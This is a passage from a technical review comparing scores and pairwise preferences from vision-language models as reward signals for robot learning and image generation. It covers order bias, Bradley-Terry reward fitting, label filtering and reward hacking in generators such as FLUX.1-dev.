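| CLIP | 0.07 | 0.67 | 1 |

With 100 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.5 is 0.05, so accuracies from 0.40 to 0.60 are hard to distinguish from guessing. Only Gemini's accuracy was outside that range on every task.

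The results of exactly 0.50 probably didn't come from random guessing, though. Random guessing would get exactly 50 out of 100 pairs right only 8% of the time, but Gemma-3 did so on seven of ten tasks. Chen and colleagues treated "unsure" as meaning that the second image was no better, so a model that always replied "unsure", or always chose the first image, would get exactly half the pairs right.

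Gemini's figures for Pass Water and Soccer are a little high because they come from a longer prompt than the one Chen and colleagues used in training. With the one-step training prompt, its accuracy was 0.58 on Pass Water instead of 0.70, and 0.73 on Soccer instead of 0.87. The policies still reached 100% success on both tasks.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more for some of the other models. Phi-3.5 labelled 58% of the cow-milking pairs correctly when it could choose either image or neither, and 90% when asked whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal. GPT-4.1-nano fell from 84% to 50% on Soccer when Chen and colleagues split its prompt into two steps. Two ways of asking for a comparison can give results this different, so a similar gap between comparisons and scores could also come from the wording.

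More accurate labels didn't always produce a better policy. In the cow-milking task, Phi-3.5's labels were more accurate than Gemini's (90% against 78%), but they led to a success rate of 81%, compared with 95% for Gemini's. The difference may be due to chance, or it may depend on which pairs each model got wrong, which average accuracy doesn't show.

### A signal that points the wrong way

CLIP got only 7% of the drawer pairs right. It can't answer a question about two images, so this figure presumably comes from comparing its similarity score for each one, which makes it a test of scores rather than of pairwise questions. The result is more than eight standard errors below chance, so CLIP can evidently tell the images apart but almost always ranks them in the wrong order.

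The Bradley-Terry model shows why this is worse for the policy than noise. If a share p of the labels on a pair favours the better image, the gap in reward that fits them best is

r(better) − r(worse) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The reward gap is 1.39 when p = 0.8, 0.41 when p = 0.6, and 0 when p = 0.5, so random error weakens the reward without reversing it. When p = 0.07, the gap is −2.59, so the agent gets more reward for keeping the drawer shut, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. A reversed reward is worse than a flat one because it teaches the agent not to open the drawer, whereas an agent with a flat reward may still open it by accident.

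The reversed signal contains plenty of information, since swapping every label would make it 93% accurate. But someone would first have to test CLIP on images with known progress to discover the reversal.

CLIP's results in training were less extreme than this suggests, since one of three agents learned to open the drawer. The images in training may have differed from those in the 100 pairs. Chen and colleagues also counted only the best saved version of each policy.

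A VLM's systematic errors usually affect one kind of image and rarely reverse the ranking for a whole task. Suppose two VLMs compare images of a robot opening a drawer, and each labels 80% of pairs correctly. The first makes its mistakes at random, so the fitted rewards keep the right order and the agent learns to open the drawer. The second makes all its mistakes on pairs where one image shows the gripper holding the handle of a closed drawer, which it ranks above an open one. Its fitted reward is highest for that image, so the agent learns to hold the handle without opening the drawer.

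### Nearly identical images

Accuracy also depends on how much the two images differ in task progress. Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs from their RL-VLM-F experiments into ten groups by the difference in true progress. As the difference grew, the VLM gave more right answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer abstentions. The trend was clearest on CartPole, Open Drawer and Soccer, but right answers outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

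Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been right. The correct labels came from each benchmark's own reward function, which on Sweep Into includes an unnecessary term for grasping the cube.

VLMs' difficulty with similar images matters because a policy chooses between small movements. Moving the gripper one centimetre left or right produces two almost identical images, and the better one must receive the higher reward. On frames only a few steps apart, the VLMs that Wu and colleagues tested mostly abstained, and were often wrong when they did choose. Random pairs from an agent's experience usually differ more, so label accuracy averaged over them overstates how well the VLM can guide a single step.

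Distillation helps here because a reward model doesn't need a direct comparison between drawers that are 40% and 42% open. If its training data compare drawers like these with ones that are 10% and 80% open, a smooth network will give them rewards in between, probably in the right order. A method that uses each comparison directly as a reward can't interpolate this way.

Scores have the same problem, and a coarse scale makes it worse, because a scale from 1 to 5 will usually give 40% and 42% the same rating. But Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy against the size of the difference only for preferences, so their results don't show whether preferences or scores fail first as the difference shrinks.

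### One judge, two kinds of question

Asking the same VLM for both scores and preferences is more informative. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind VLM-AR3L) did this for written answers to questions about images. The researchers collected about 17,000 answers from six VLMs, then had VLMs score some from 1 to 5 and compare others in pairs. Six of the researchers judged the answers by hand.

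| Measure | GPT-4V | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between VLM and human scores | 0.490 | 0.304 |
| Accuracy of comparisons, without ties | 77.3% | 61.5% |
| Scores that human reviewers accepted | 69.9% | 67.7% |
| Comparisons that human reviewers accepted | 79.3% | 72.4% |
| Scores with the same answer in most of six repeats | 61.1% | 5.4% |
| Comparisons with the same answer in most of six repeats | 67.5% | 54.7% |

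Comparisons look better on every measure, but the first two rows are in different units. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of ρ would mean that the VLM's scores put a random pair in the human order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This conversion gives about 66% for GPT-4V and 60% for Gemini, which would put comparisons ahead by 11 points for GPT-4V and by less than 2 for Gemini. The conversion is rough, partly because the scores cover answers to many different questions, while each comparison is between two answers to the same question.

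The consistency figures also favour comparisons because the judge chooses from three answers (first, second or tie) instead of five. A judge that answered at random would give the same answer in most of six repeats about 30% of the time for comparisons and 8% for scores. Gemini's 5.4% for scores is below even this random rate, which is especially odd because it gave most answers a score of around 4, and that should have made its scores repeatable. Another factor, such as replies in the wrong format, may have lowered the figure.

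The cluster of scores around 4 is a clear case of poor calibration, and LLaVA and CogVLM had the same problem. A comparison avoids it by forcing a choice, but the same three models often picked a winner where the human judges saw a tie.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* is now mainly of historical interest. Its models date from 2023 and early 2024, and it tests how well they judge written answers, which is a different skill from judging a robot's progress on a task.

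### When scores contradict preferences

*TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from RL-VLM-F, provides evidence from newer models and robot videos. The researchers had GPT-5-mini score videos from 1 to 5 for task progress and compare videos of the same task, with ties allowed. They also collected both kinds of label for written answers about the videos. In 20.15% of the pairs with both kinds of label, the item with the higher score lost the comparison.

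TrustJudge, an earlier method that replaces a single score with an average of the possible scores weighted by the model's probabilities, left the rate of these reversals about the same, at 20.46%. If the reversals came mainly from random error in the scores, averaging should have reduced them, so GPT-5-mini seems to apply somewhat different standards when it scores and when it compares. The test isn't conclusive, because averaging can also create new reversals by turning two equal scores into slightly different ones.

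Circular preferences were much rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of groups. The groups contained at most three items, so few circles were possible, but random choices among three items would be circular a quarter of the time.

Comparisons matched human judgments more closely than scores did. On 1,000 test examples, the small model that the researchers trained had a rank correlation with human judgments of 0.55 when it compared and 0.42 when it scored. The researchers report that comparisons also did better with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-32B, so the advantage isn't confined to old or weak models.

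The results on the full test set suggest that the scores were weak. GPT-5-mini compared videos correctly 82.4% of the time, with three answers to choose from. Its scores were off by an average of 1.0 on the scale from 1 to 5. A judge that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 if all five scores were equally common in the human labels. GPT-5-mini did better on RoboRewardBench, another test of scores for robot videos, where Liang and colleagues list its average error as 0.69.

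*TrustRoboReward* resolves the contradictions by trusting the preferences and editing the scores:

1. Put the items in each group in order from worst to best according to the preferences.
2. Find the scores that are closest to the originals, in squared error, and never decrease along that order.
3. Round the results to whole numbers.

Suppose comparisons rank three videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 4, 2 and 5. The first two scores are in the wrong order, so the procedure replaces both with their average, giving 3, 3 and 5. This always removes every reversal, but partly by turning reversals into ties. Here, the second video still beats the first in the comparison, but their scores are equal.

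The edited scores are closer to the truth than the originals, apart from rounding, if the preferences are right, but the procedure also copies any systematic error in the preferences into the scores.

Training on the edited data raised the share of pairs on which the small model's scores and preferences agreed from 64.8% to 71.9%. Its accuracy rose much less, from 77.1 to 78.0 on an overall measure out of 100. That gain may not come from the editing alone, because the full method also includes a stage of reinforcement learning on the edited scores, and the version trained on unedited data had no such stage. Without it, accuracy with the edited data was 76.6, slightly below the 77.1 with unedited data.

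Training can also reverse the advantage of comparisons. The larger RoboReward model, which was trained on scores, scored videos more accurately than any other model in the study, including GPT-5-mini, but it was right only 61% of the time when comparing two videos. For a model like this, it may be better to ask for scores and rank the videos by them.

### Comparisons as training data for a scorer

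Liang and colleagues use comparisons to train a better scorer, Robometer, on more than a million videos of robots and people. Its progress labels suit successful demonstrations but not failed attempts, in which a robot may pick up a cup, carry it most of the way and then drop it. A successful attempt is still clearly better than a failed one, so the model can learn from comparing the two.

The training data therefore also included pairs of videos. Some pairs contrast a success with a failure, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one. Others contrast a video of the requested task with one of a different task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards. The labels for these pairs come from the data, not a VLM's opinion, so training on them tests how useful comparisons are for training but not how accurately a VLM compares videos.

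They then tested three versions on videos from scenes that were not in the training data, some of them with unfamiliar robots:

| Training data | Correlation with time in successful videos | Kendall's τ between attempts | Reward gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

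Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. The model trained only on progress labels tracked progress through a successful attempt almost perfectly, but it ranked pairs of attempts poorly. Adding comparisons to the training data largely fixed this. In two simulated tasks, agents also learned faster with the full model than with versions trained without comparisons or without failed attempts.

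These experiments support adding comparisons to scores but not replacing scores with them, because they don't include a version trained on comparisons alone. When Liang and colleagues varied the weights of the two losses, equal weights worked best. The choice of pairs also mattered, since τ fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without the reversed videos.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing both videos together. In the standard version, the network processes both videos at once and predicts which is better. In the alternative, it scores each video separately and is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss on the two scores. The alternative reached a τ of only 0.33, about the same as with progress labels alone. Most of the gain therefore came from processing the videos together rather than from the pairwise labels.

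Comparing two items doesn't help if the VLM sees too little of each. Liang and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini only the last frame of each video, using the RL-VLM-F prompt. It picked the better attempt at a task just 55.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Robometer, which saw the whole videos. It isn't clear how they counted abstentions, which could have lowered GPT-5-mini's figure. Even so, 55.5% is far below the 82.4% that the same model achieved on whole videos in *TrustRoboReward*.

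Scores from GPT-5-mini did at least as well on the same collection of videos. When it estimated progress from shuffled frames, its τ was 0.19, equivalent to ranking about 60% of pairs correctly if ties count as half right. Scoring can therefore beat comparison when the scoring model sees more of the video.

### Filtering doubtful labels

Ghosh and colleagues accept that many labels will be wrong and try to find the bad ones. Their method, PrefVLM, derives preferences from CLIP-style scores, then checks each one against the reward model's current prediction. The measure of disagreement is

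D = −ln P(the item that the VLM chose)

where P is the probability that the reward model gives to that choice. The check relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. Early in training, a label that disagrees strongly with the network is therefore more likely to be wrong.

PrefVLM treats labels in three ways. If D is below a lower threshold, it keeps the label. If D is above an upper threshold, it swaps the label. People then judge a random selection of the pairs in between, as many as the budget allows. The lower threshold is

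−ln ρ + αρ + βs

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels that passed the previous check, α is a constant of at most 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of D. The factor β shrinks during training, which makes the filter stricter.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3. If the reward model gives the VLM's choice a probability of 0.6, D is 0.5 and the method keeps the label. At a probability of 0.2, D is 1.6 and a person may judge the pair. At 0.02, D is 3.9 and the method swaps the label.

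This works well for scattered mistakes, but it can make a systematic error worse. If CLIP gets 93% of the drawer pairs wrong, the reward model will learn the reversed order. The filter is then likely to swap the few correct labels, because they conflict most with the reward model's predictions. The human judgments provide some protection, because PrefVLM also uses them to adjust the VLM. It does this by training two small layers on top of the frozen VLM, and these layers also learn to predict the robot's action from two consecutive images. On simulated manipulation tasks, PrefVLM matched or beat other preference methods with as little as half the human labelling.

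### Where comparisons have the advantage

Comparisons are probably more accurate than scores when a general-purpose VLM sees enough of both attempts and the attempts clearly differ. The evidence that comparisons are more consistent is weaker, because the repeat tests favour questions with fewer possible answers. Comparisons have no clear advantage when the images are almost identical, when the VLM sees only the last frame of each attempt, or when it has been trained to score.

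None of these studies turns a VLM's scores into preferences and tests them on the same pairs of robot images as its direct comparisons. That test would measure both methods on the same scale, and sorting the pairs by their difference in progress would show which one fails first as that difference shrinks. Repeating each query would separate random error from systematic error. If both methods get the same pairs wrong, the VLM is misreading the scene, and switching between scores and comparisons won't help.

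## Order bias in comparisons and its effect on the fitted reward

Comparing two images introduces a source of error that scoring a single image does not, because one of the two has to come first in the prompt. A VLM with order bias tends to choose an image because of its position, regardless of what it shows. If a program puts the images in random order, this bias mostly weakens the fitted reward, but if it always puts the later image second, the bias can teach the agent that later images are better.

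### Ovis2 and Qwen3-VL on robot images

Müller and Kudenko measured the bias when they checked the labels for VLM-PBRS, their reward-shaping method. For each task, they took 100 images from expert attempts and had the VLM compare each image with itself and with every other image in both orders, for a total of 10,000 comparisons. A VLM with no order bias would choose the first and second image about equally often.

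| Task | VLM | First image | Second image | No preference | Second image's share of stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | Ovis2 | 1,906 | 8,094 | 0 | 81% |
| Open a window | Ovis2 | 639 | 9,361 | 0 | 94% |
| Open a drawer | Ovis2 | 567 | 9,335 | 98 | 94% |
| Open a door | Ovis2 | 1,117 | 8,857 | 26 | 89% |
| Open a microwave | Qwen3-VL | 5,436 | 3,951 | 613 | 42% |
| Turn on a burner | Qwen3-VL | 5,356 | 4,081 | 563 | 43% |
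| Flip a light switch | Qwen3-VL | 3,703 | 5,590 | 707 | 60% |

Ovis2 strongly favoured the second image on all four of its tasks. On the button and window tasks it never abstained, so it named a winner even in the 100 comparisons where the two images were identical.

Qwen3-VL had a much weaker bias, and its direction varied by task. Some of the difference between the two models may come from the prompt. For the kitchen tasks, the prompt also included guidance on weighing the object's state against the gripper's position and an instruction to think step by step.

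### Other models and other places

Two audits from 2026 found order effects in image judges outside robotics. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) gave VLMs three or four generated images and asked which best fitted a prompt. The test used 300 prompts and showed the images for each in three different orders. Qwen3-VL-4B chose the first image in 49% of its calls, against 28% expected by chance. Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes did not reduce the bias, so the model was responding to the image's position rather than its label.

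The larger Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first image 27% of the time, which is close to chance, but it changed its choice on 43% of the prompts when the order of the images changed. A model can therefore be sensitive to order without favouring any one position. Over many pairs, this instability acts more like random error than bias.

*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes 309 questions built from figures in computer vision papers. Each question asked which of two to four image crops was best on some criterion, such as sharpness. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same crop in every order on 65% of the questions, and the small model Gemma-4-E4B on only 20%. Random answers would have been the same in every order on 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-codex and MiMo v2.5 favoured the last option, choosing it 36% to 39% of the time instead of the expected 30%. Gemma-4-E4B did not favour the last option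 on these questions. On a larger set whose prompts included the figure captions, it chose the last option 51% of the time, although that option was correct only 39% of the time.

The size of the effect also depends on the material. *AesRM* (2026), a paper on judging the look of videos, tested a general reward model called UniRM by swapping the two videos in each pair. The verdict flipped on 30% of the pairs in one benchmark and 10% in another. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared six open VLMs with professional designers and found that position decided the verdict on 44% to 87% of the image pairs, depending on the model.

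Larger models often show less order bias, but not reliably. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) had VLMs compare two written answers about an image and measured how much accuracy changed when the answers swapped places. On general questions, the change was 18 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-2B, 36 for the 4B version, 2 for the 8B version and 6 for the 32B version. These figures measure the effect of text order, so they may not apply to image order.

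In *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem, how the position of an image affects how well a model reads it. They gave models 5 to 20 images at once and asked them to answer the same question for each image, such as how many cats it contains. Most open models did best on the last images. GPT-4o did best on those at the beginning and end, and worst on those in the middle.

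Tian and colleagues trace order bias partly to causal attention, which lets each part of the input draw on what came before it but not on what comes after. A VLM can therefore use the first image when processing the second, but not the reverse. This could make the comparison lopsided, but we can't predict from it which image will win, because a model that reads an image more accurately won't necessarily prefer it. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

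### How much the reward shrinks

Suppose a VLM names the second image regardless of content with probability b. Otherwise it judges the content, and is right with probability a. If the better image is equally likely to be in either place, naming the second image by default is right half the time. The label is therefore right with probability

p = (1 − b)a + b/2

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, p is 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. The bias reduces the Bradley-Terry gap that best fits the labels from ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. The better image still gets the higher reward, but the gap is less than a third as large.

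Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the formula shows why the sign survives:

p − 1/2 = (1 − b)(a − 1/2)

If a is above one half, so is p, unless the VLM always names the second image. With random order, the bias therefore can't reverse a correct ranking or fix a wrong one.

The bias also shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. With b = 0.6, the gap for an obvious difference, which the VLM would get right 99% of the time without the bias, shrinks from 4.6 to 0.83. The gap for a subtle difference, which it would get right 60% of the time, shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16. The obvious gap therefore goes from 11 times the size of the subtle one to only 5 times. This can change whether a safe policy or a risky one is best.

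The information in each label also falls, from at most 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy to about 0.08 bits at 66%. With few labels, the remaining gap can easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

These formulas assume that the VLM defaults to the second image equally often, whichever image is better and however similar the two are. Seo provides some support for this. When the image order was swapped, Qwen3-VL-4B changed its choice on 63% of the prompts where the candidates' human ratings were closest together and on 54% of those where they were furthest apart.

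A team can measure b with images whose true progress it knows. The VLM's accuracy is b + (1 − b)a when the better image is second and (1 − b)a when it is first, so the difference between the two accuracies is b. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) found a gap of 34.6 points between the two orders when Qwen3-VL-8B compared generated images, or a b of about 0.35. The counts for the kitchen tasks imply 0.14 to 0.20 for the same model, and Seo found almost no preference for any position. Because these results differ so much, a published figure for a model is a poor substitute for measuring b with the team's own prompt and images.

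### When the later frame always comes second

Anyone asking a VLM about progress might naturally put the earlier frame first and the later frame second. With the same a and b as before, the later frame then wins with probability

- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 if it is better
- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 if it is worse

The VLM usually prefers the later frame, whether it shows a better or worse state, so the fitted reward favors states that occur later. Suppose a robot is meant to lift a cup but often knocks it over, and the cup stays down once it falls. The standing cup then always appears before the fallen one. As a result, the VLM prefers the fallen cup in 64% of these comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.58 higher than the standing cup.

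Order bias is less of a risk for changes that can happen in either direction. If a robot opens a drawer as often as it closes it, the open drawer wins 96% of comparisons when it comes later and 36% when it comes earlier. The average is 66%, the same as with random order. But if more than about 77% of the pairs show the drawer closing, the closed drawer gets the higher reward.

With a fixed order, a worse frame wins more than half the time whenever b is greater than 1 − 1/(2a), which is 0.44 for a = 0.9. A VLM that strongly favours the first image makes the opposite mistake and scores real progress as a setback.

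RL-VLM-F and VLM-PBRS avoid the problem by drawing both images at random from the agent's experience. A method that compares each frame with an earlier one needs another safeguard. VLM-AR3L, for example, compares each pair in both orders and gives no reward when the answer depends on the order.

### Estimating what Ovis2 got right

Müller and Kudenko didn't publish estimates of a and b, but applying the formula above to their counts for Ovis2 gives estimates for each task.

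On the window task, Ovis2 picked the first image 639 times. If it defaults only to the second image, all 639 of those answers were based on content. Every pair appeared in both orders, so about as many content-based answers should have favored the second image, for a total of about 1,278. Excluding the 100 comparisons of an image with itself, the remaining 8,622 answers were defaults, and half of them, 4,311, should have been right by chance. Ovis2 gave 5,470 right answers in total, which leaves 1,159 right answers among the 1,278 content-based ones, or about 91%.

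| Task | Published accuracy | Estimated b | Estimated a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Open a window | 54.7% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | 0.88–0.89 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Open a door | 48.5% | 0.77 | 0.45 |

The ranges for the drawer depend on whether the abstentions were on identical images or on different ones.

Ovis2's accuracy was close to 50% on both the window and drawer tasks, but when it judged the content, it was mostly right on the window task and mostly wrong on the drawer task. Both sets of labels therefore produce a weak reward, and the one for the drawer task points in the wrong direction. The window reward points in the right direction, which may help explain why using the fitted reward directly helped agents learn to open the window despite the low accuracy.

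The estimate for the window depends only partly on the independence assumption. When Ovis2 chooses different images in the two orders of a pair, exactly one of its answers is right. These contradictory pairs therefore have an accuracy of 50%, and any surplus of right answers must come from pairs where the same image won both times. There are at most 639 such pairs, because each includes one vote for the image shown first. To produce the observed surplus, Ovis2 must have been right on at least 91% of them.

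Independence is needed only to assume that Ovis2 would have done equally well on the pairs where it defaulted. If those pairs were harder, it would probably have been less accurate on them. The images for each of these tasks also came from only two attempts, so a few misleading views could explain much of the drawer result.

### Asking in both orders

Putting the images in random order requires no extra queries and keeps order bias from rewarding lateness, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage in reward differences. Neither does asking about each pair in both orders and keeping both answers. In a Bradley-Terry fit, two contradictory answers act like a tie and pull the two rewards together. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, point out that a judge that always chose the first item would, over both orders, make every item look equally good.

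A program can instead keep only the pairs where the same image wins in both orders. *Visual Persuasion* (2026), which studies what influences VLMs' choices, used a similar check to mark inconsistent pairs so that the researchers could discard or separately analyse them.

Suppose again that a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, and that the VLM defaults in either both orders of a pair or neither. Then 40% of the pairs are kept, 90% of their labels are right, and the fitted gap returns to 2.2. But each pair takes two queries, so each usable label takes five queries on average.

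Filtering would take many more queries per usable label with Ovis2. At most 13% of the window pairs could survive, so each usable label would take at least 15 queries. At most 11% of the drawer pairs could survive, and about 70% of those labels would probably be wrong. Filtering would therefore improve the window labels but make the drawer labels considerably worse, because it would remove the default answers that had been diluting the wrong ones.

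Seo tested this filter on the image choices. On a human rating scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-VL-4B's choices scored 0.039 higher on average than random ones. The advantage was 0.141 on the 40% of prompts where it chose the same image in all three orders. On the rest, its choices were slightly worse than random. A majority vote over the three orders raised the average advantage across all prompts to 0.065 without rejecting any. Both methods increased the time per decision from 3.5 to 10.6 seconds.

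The same filter was much less useful with the 8B model. The 8B model's choices on the rejected prompts still beat random ones by 0.068, so the filter mostly threw away good answers. Filtering by agreement between two different judges can work even less well, since judges with the same bias can agree on an image only because of its position. Where Qwen3-VL-4B agreed with a weaker model that also favoured the first positions, its choices scored 0.060 below random ones.

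Another drawback for training a reward model is that the filter will probably reject pairs of similar images more often, and those pairs guide small movements.

### Using the VLM's probabilities

A program that can read the probability a VLM gives each answer can average over the two orders before picking a winner. Suppose a VLM gives image X a probability of 0.9 when X is second and 0.4 when X is first. The two verdicts contradict each other, but the average is 0.65, so X wins. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on written answers, with the language model Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. Averaging before choosing gave 73.1% accuracy, against 56.7% for choosing a winner in each order and then combining the verdicts. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as half right.

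Vu and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. Averaging over all orders raised the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B by 9.7 percentage points on their larger set of questions and took an average of 2.8 calls per question. A simple vote over the orders lowered the accuracy of five of the six judges tested, partly because tied votes counted as wrong.

Liusie and colleagues correct for position with a single call per pair. If p is the probability the judge gives to the first item, they replace it with

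p′ = αp / (αp + 1 − p)

and choose α so that, over many comparisons, each place wins half the time. Suppose a VLM gives the first image 0.3 when that image is better and 0.2 when it is worse. Without a correction, the second image always wins. With α = 3, the probabilities become 0.56 and 0.43, and the better image wins both times.

With this correction, the accuracy of the language model FlanT5-11B at judging whether summaries were consistent with their source rose from 70.3% to 76.7%. FlanT5-11B was one of the more biased judges, and those with little bias gained less. The correction also works only if the probabilities change with the content, so no value of α can recover a preference from a VLM that gives the second image 0.95 whatever the images show.

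Vu and colleagues tried a related correction called PriDe on Gemma-4-E4B, and it added only 0.9 points. PriDe estimated that the model favored each position almost equally, so there was little to correct. The model's answers still changed with the order, but in ways that a single adjustment per position doesn't capture.

### A position term in the Bradley-Terry model

Many commercial VLMs return only text, which rules out reweighting their probabilities. A team can still allow for position when it fits the reward model, by adding a constant c for the second place:

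P(second image preferred) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(second) − r(first) + c))]

A constant added to the second image's score during fitting accounts for the general preference for the second image, just as a chess prediction might give the player with the white pieces a few extra rating points. The program leaves the constant out when it computes rewards for the agent.

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the second image wins 96% of the time when it is better and 64% of the time when it is worse. A reward gap of r = 1.30 and a constant of c = 1.88 fit both figures. This gap is about twice the 0.66 from the ordinary fit and requires no extra queries. The improvement comes from treating the two kinds of answer differently. In this example, a vote for the first image is right 90% of the time and a vote for the second only 60% of the time, but the ordinary loss gives them equal weight.

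A single query gives about 0.13 bits of information if the fit takes the order into account, compared with 0.11 bits per query for the two-order filter, which asks twice and keeps the agreements. This calculation assumes the same b for every pair. The order also needs to be random, because if the later image always comes second, c will absorb some of the real progress along with the bias. Neither RL-VLM-F nor VLM-PBRS includes a constant like c in its loss.

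### Changing the judge

Vu and colleagues trained Gemma-4-E4B to be less sensitive to the order of the options. Each training example contained a preferred and a rejected reply that differed only in the letter of the chosen image. They repeated every question with the options rotated through all positions, so the right answer appeared equally often in each position.

After training with rotated copies of the questions, accuracy on questions from unseen papers rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. Training without the rotated copies raised it only to 52.4%, and training with one reordered copy per question raised it to 57.7%. The rotated copies also gave the model more examples, so the gain may not be entirely due to the balanced order. The model chose the last option 44% of the time, down from 51%, but that option was right for only 39% of questions.

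Training like this takes thousands of questions with known answers. A robotics team could produce them in a simulator that records true progress, but a judge trained on one set of tasks might become biased again on another.

Tian and colleagues instead change how a model processes images, without further training. Their method, SoFA, mixes ordinary causal attention with attention in both directions, so the model's representation of an earlier image can also include information from later ones. It improved average accuracy on existing multi-image benchmarks by 2 to 3 percentage points. SoFA requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with most commercial VLMs.

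Changing the instructions seems to help less. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* has a VLM write criteria before it compares two images. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote these criteria without human examples, the 34.6-point gap between the two orders shrank by only 3 to 5 points.

### What single images avoid

A VLM that scores one image at a time can't favour an image because it came first or second. CLIP similarity doesn't depend on order either, and in Seo's audit this was enough for CLIP to beat Qwen3-VL-4B. CLIP's advantage over random choice was 0.069, compared with 0.039 for Qwen3-VL-4B. But Qwen3-VL-8B had an advantage of 0.097, so avoiding order bias doesn't make up for weaker judgement.

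Order can also affect the score of a single item. A VLM that scores a clip from several frames may read some frames better than others depending on their position, as Tian and colleagues found with sets of images. If it overlooks the middle of an attempt, it may miss the robot dropping the cup and picking it up again.

Scores are also sensitive to the rest of the prompt. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B score written answers from 1 to 9, then averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The better answer got the higher score 72.7% of the time when the prompt asked for a short explanation first, and 79.3% when it didn't. With GPT-4o, using only the most likely score, changing the scale from 1–9 to 1–99 lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 81.7%. Swapping two images easily exposes order bias, but scoring has no equally simple test because there is no obvious second version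 of the prompt that should give exactly the same score.

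## Scores, win rates and reward hacking in image generation

Image generators allow a more direct test of scores against comparisons than robots do. The generator makes several images from one prompt, and a VLM-based judge either scores each image or compares them in pairs. The images are all the judge has to assess. Reward hacking is also easy to see, because the scores keep rising while the images get worse.

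### What a hacked generator produces

Wang, Li and colleagues (not the group behind RL-VLM-F) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from two judges, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, in *Pref-GRPO* (2025). With HPSv2, image quality collapsed after about 160 training steps, and the colours became heavily oversaturated while the score kept climbing. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

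UnifiedReward is a VLM trained to score images. HPSv2 is a version of CLIP fitted to human preferences, but it scores one image at a time. HPSv2's failure therefore bears on how to use the judge while training the generator, and is not evidence against collecting preferences.

Other groups have seen similar effects. In *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026), training on a later version of HPSv2 led to exaggerated highlights and contrast, and training on the judge PickScore led to darker tones and blurry edges. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro. Training with HPS led to garish colours, while training with a reward from an object detector led to plain scenes with centred objects. Every reward they tried also led to structural errors, such as duplicated limbs, and combining two rewards only partly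 helped.

Hong and colleagues then tested the judges on 202 pairs in which one image had such errors and the other did not. HPS scored the image without errors higher in 108 pairs and lower in 94, which is close to guessing. UnifiedReward was right in 86 pairs and wrong in 24, but it gave equal scores in the other 92, where its reward would do nothing to discourage the errors.

### Group-relative training

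FLUX.1-dev starts from random noise and removes it in a series of steps. The policy is the rule for each step, and the reward arrives only when the image is finished. Most of the experiments here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works like this:

1. The generator makes a group of images from the same prompt, with some randomness in the steps so that the images differ.
2. The judge gives each image a reward.
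3. The program converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The update makes the steps behind images with positive advantages more likely and those behind images with negative advantages less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps the policy from moving too far at once.

In GRPO, adding a constant to every reward in the group or doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter here that preferences don't determine a zero point, and GRPO already treats absolute scores as relative ones.

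Wang and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores causes the reward hacking. All the images in a group come from the same prompt, and in their experiments from the same starting noise, so they often look alike and get nearly equal scores. The standard deviation is then tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences in score into large advantages, which they call illusory advantages.

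Their method, Pref-GRPO, has the judge compare every pair of images in the group. The reward is an image's win rate, which is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

wᵢ = wins of image i / (G − 1)

where G is the number of images. The win rates then go through the same GRPO formula as scores would. Wang and colleagues expect them to help because they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 and so have a much larger standard deviation.

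### Eight nearly equal images

The table shows two groups of eight images whose scores differ by a few hundredths. The judge ranks the images in the same order in both groups, so pairwise comparisons that agree with the scores give the same win rates.

| Image | Even scores | Advantage | Scores with an outlier | Advantage | Win rate | Advantage |
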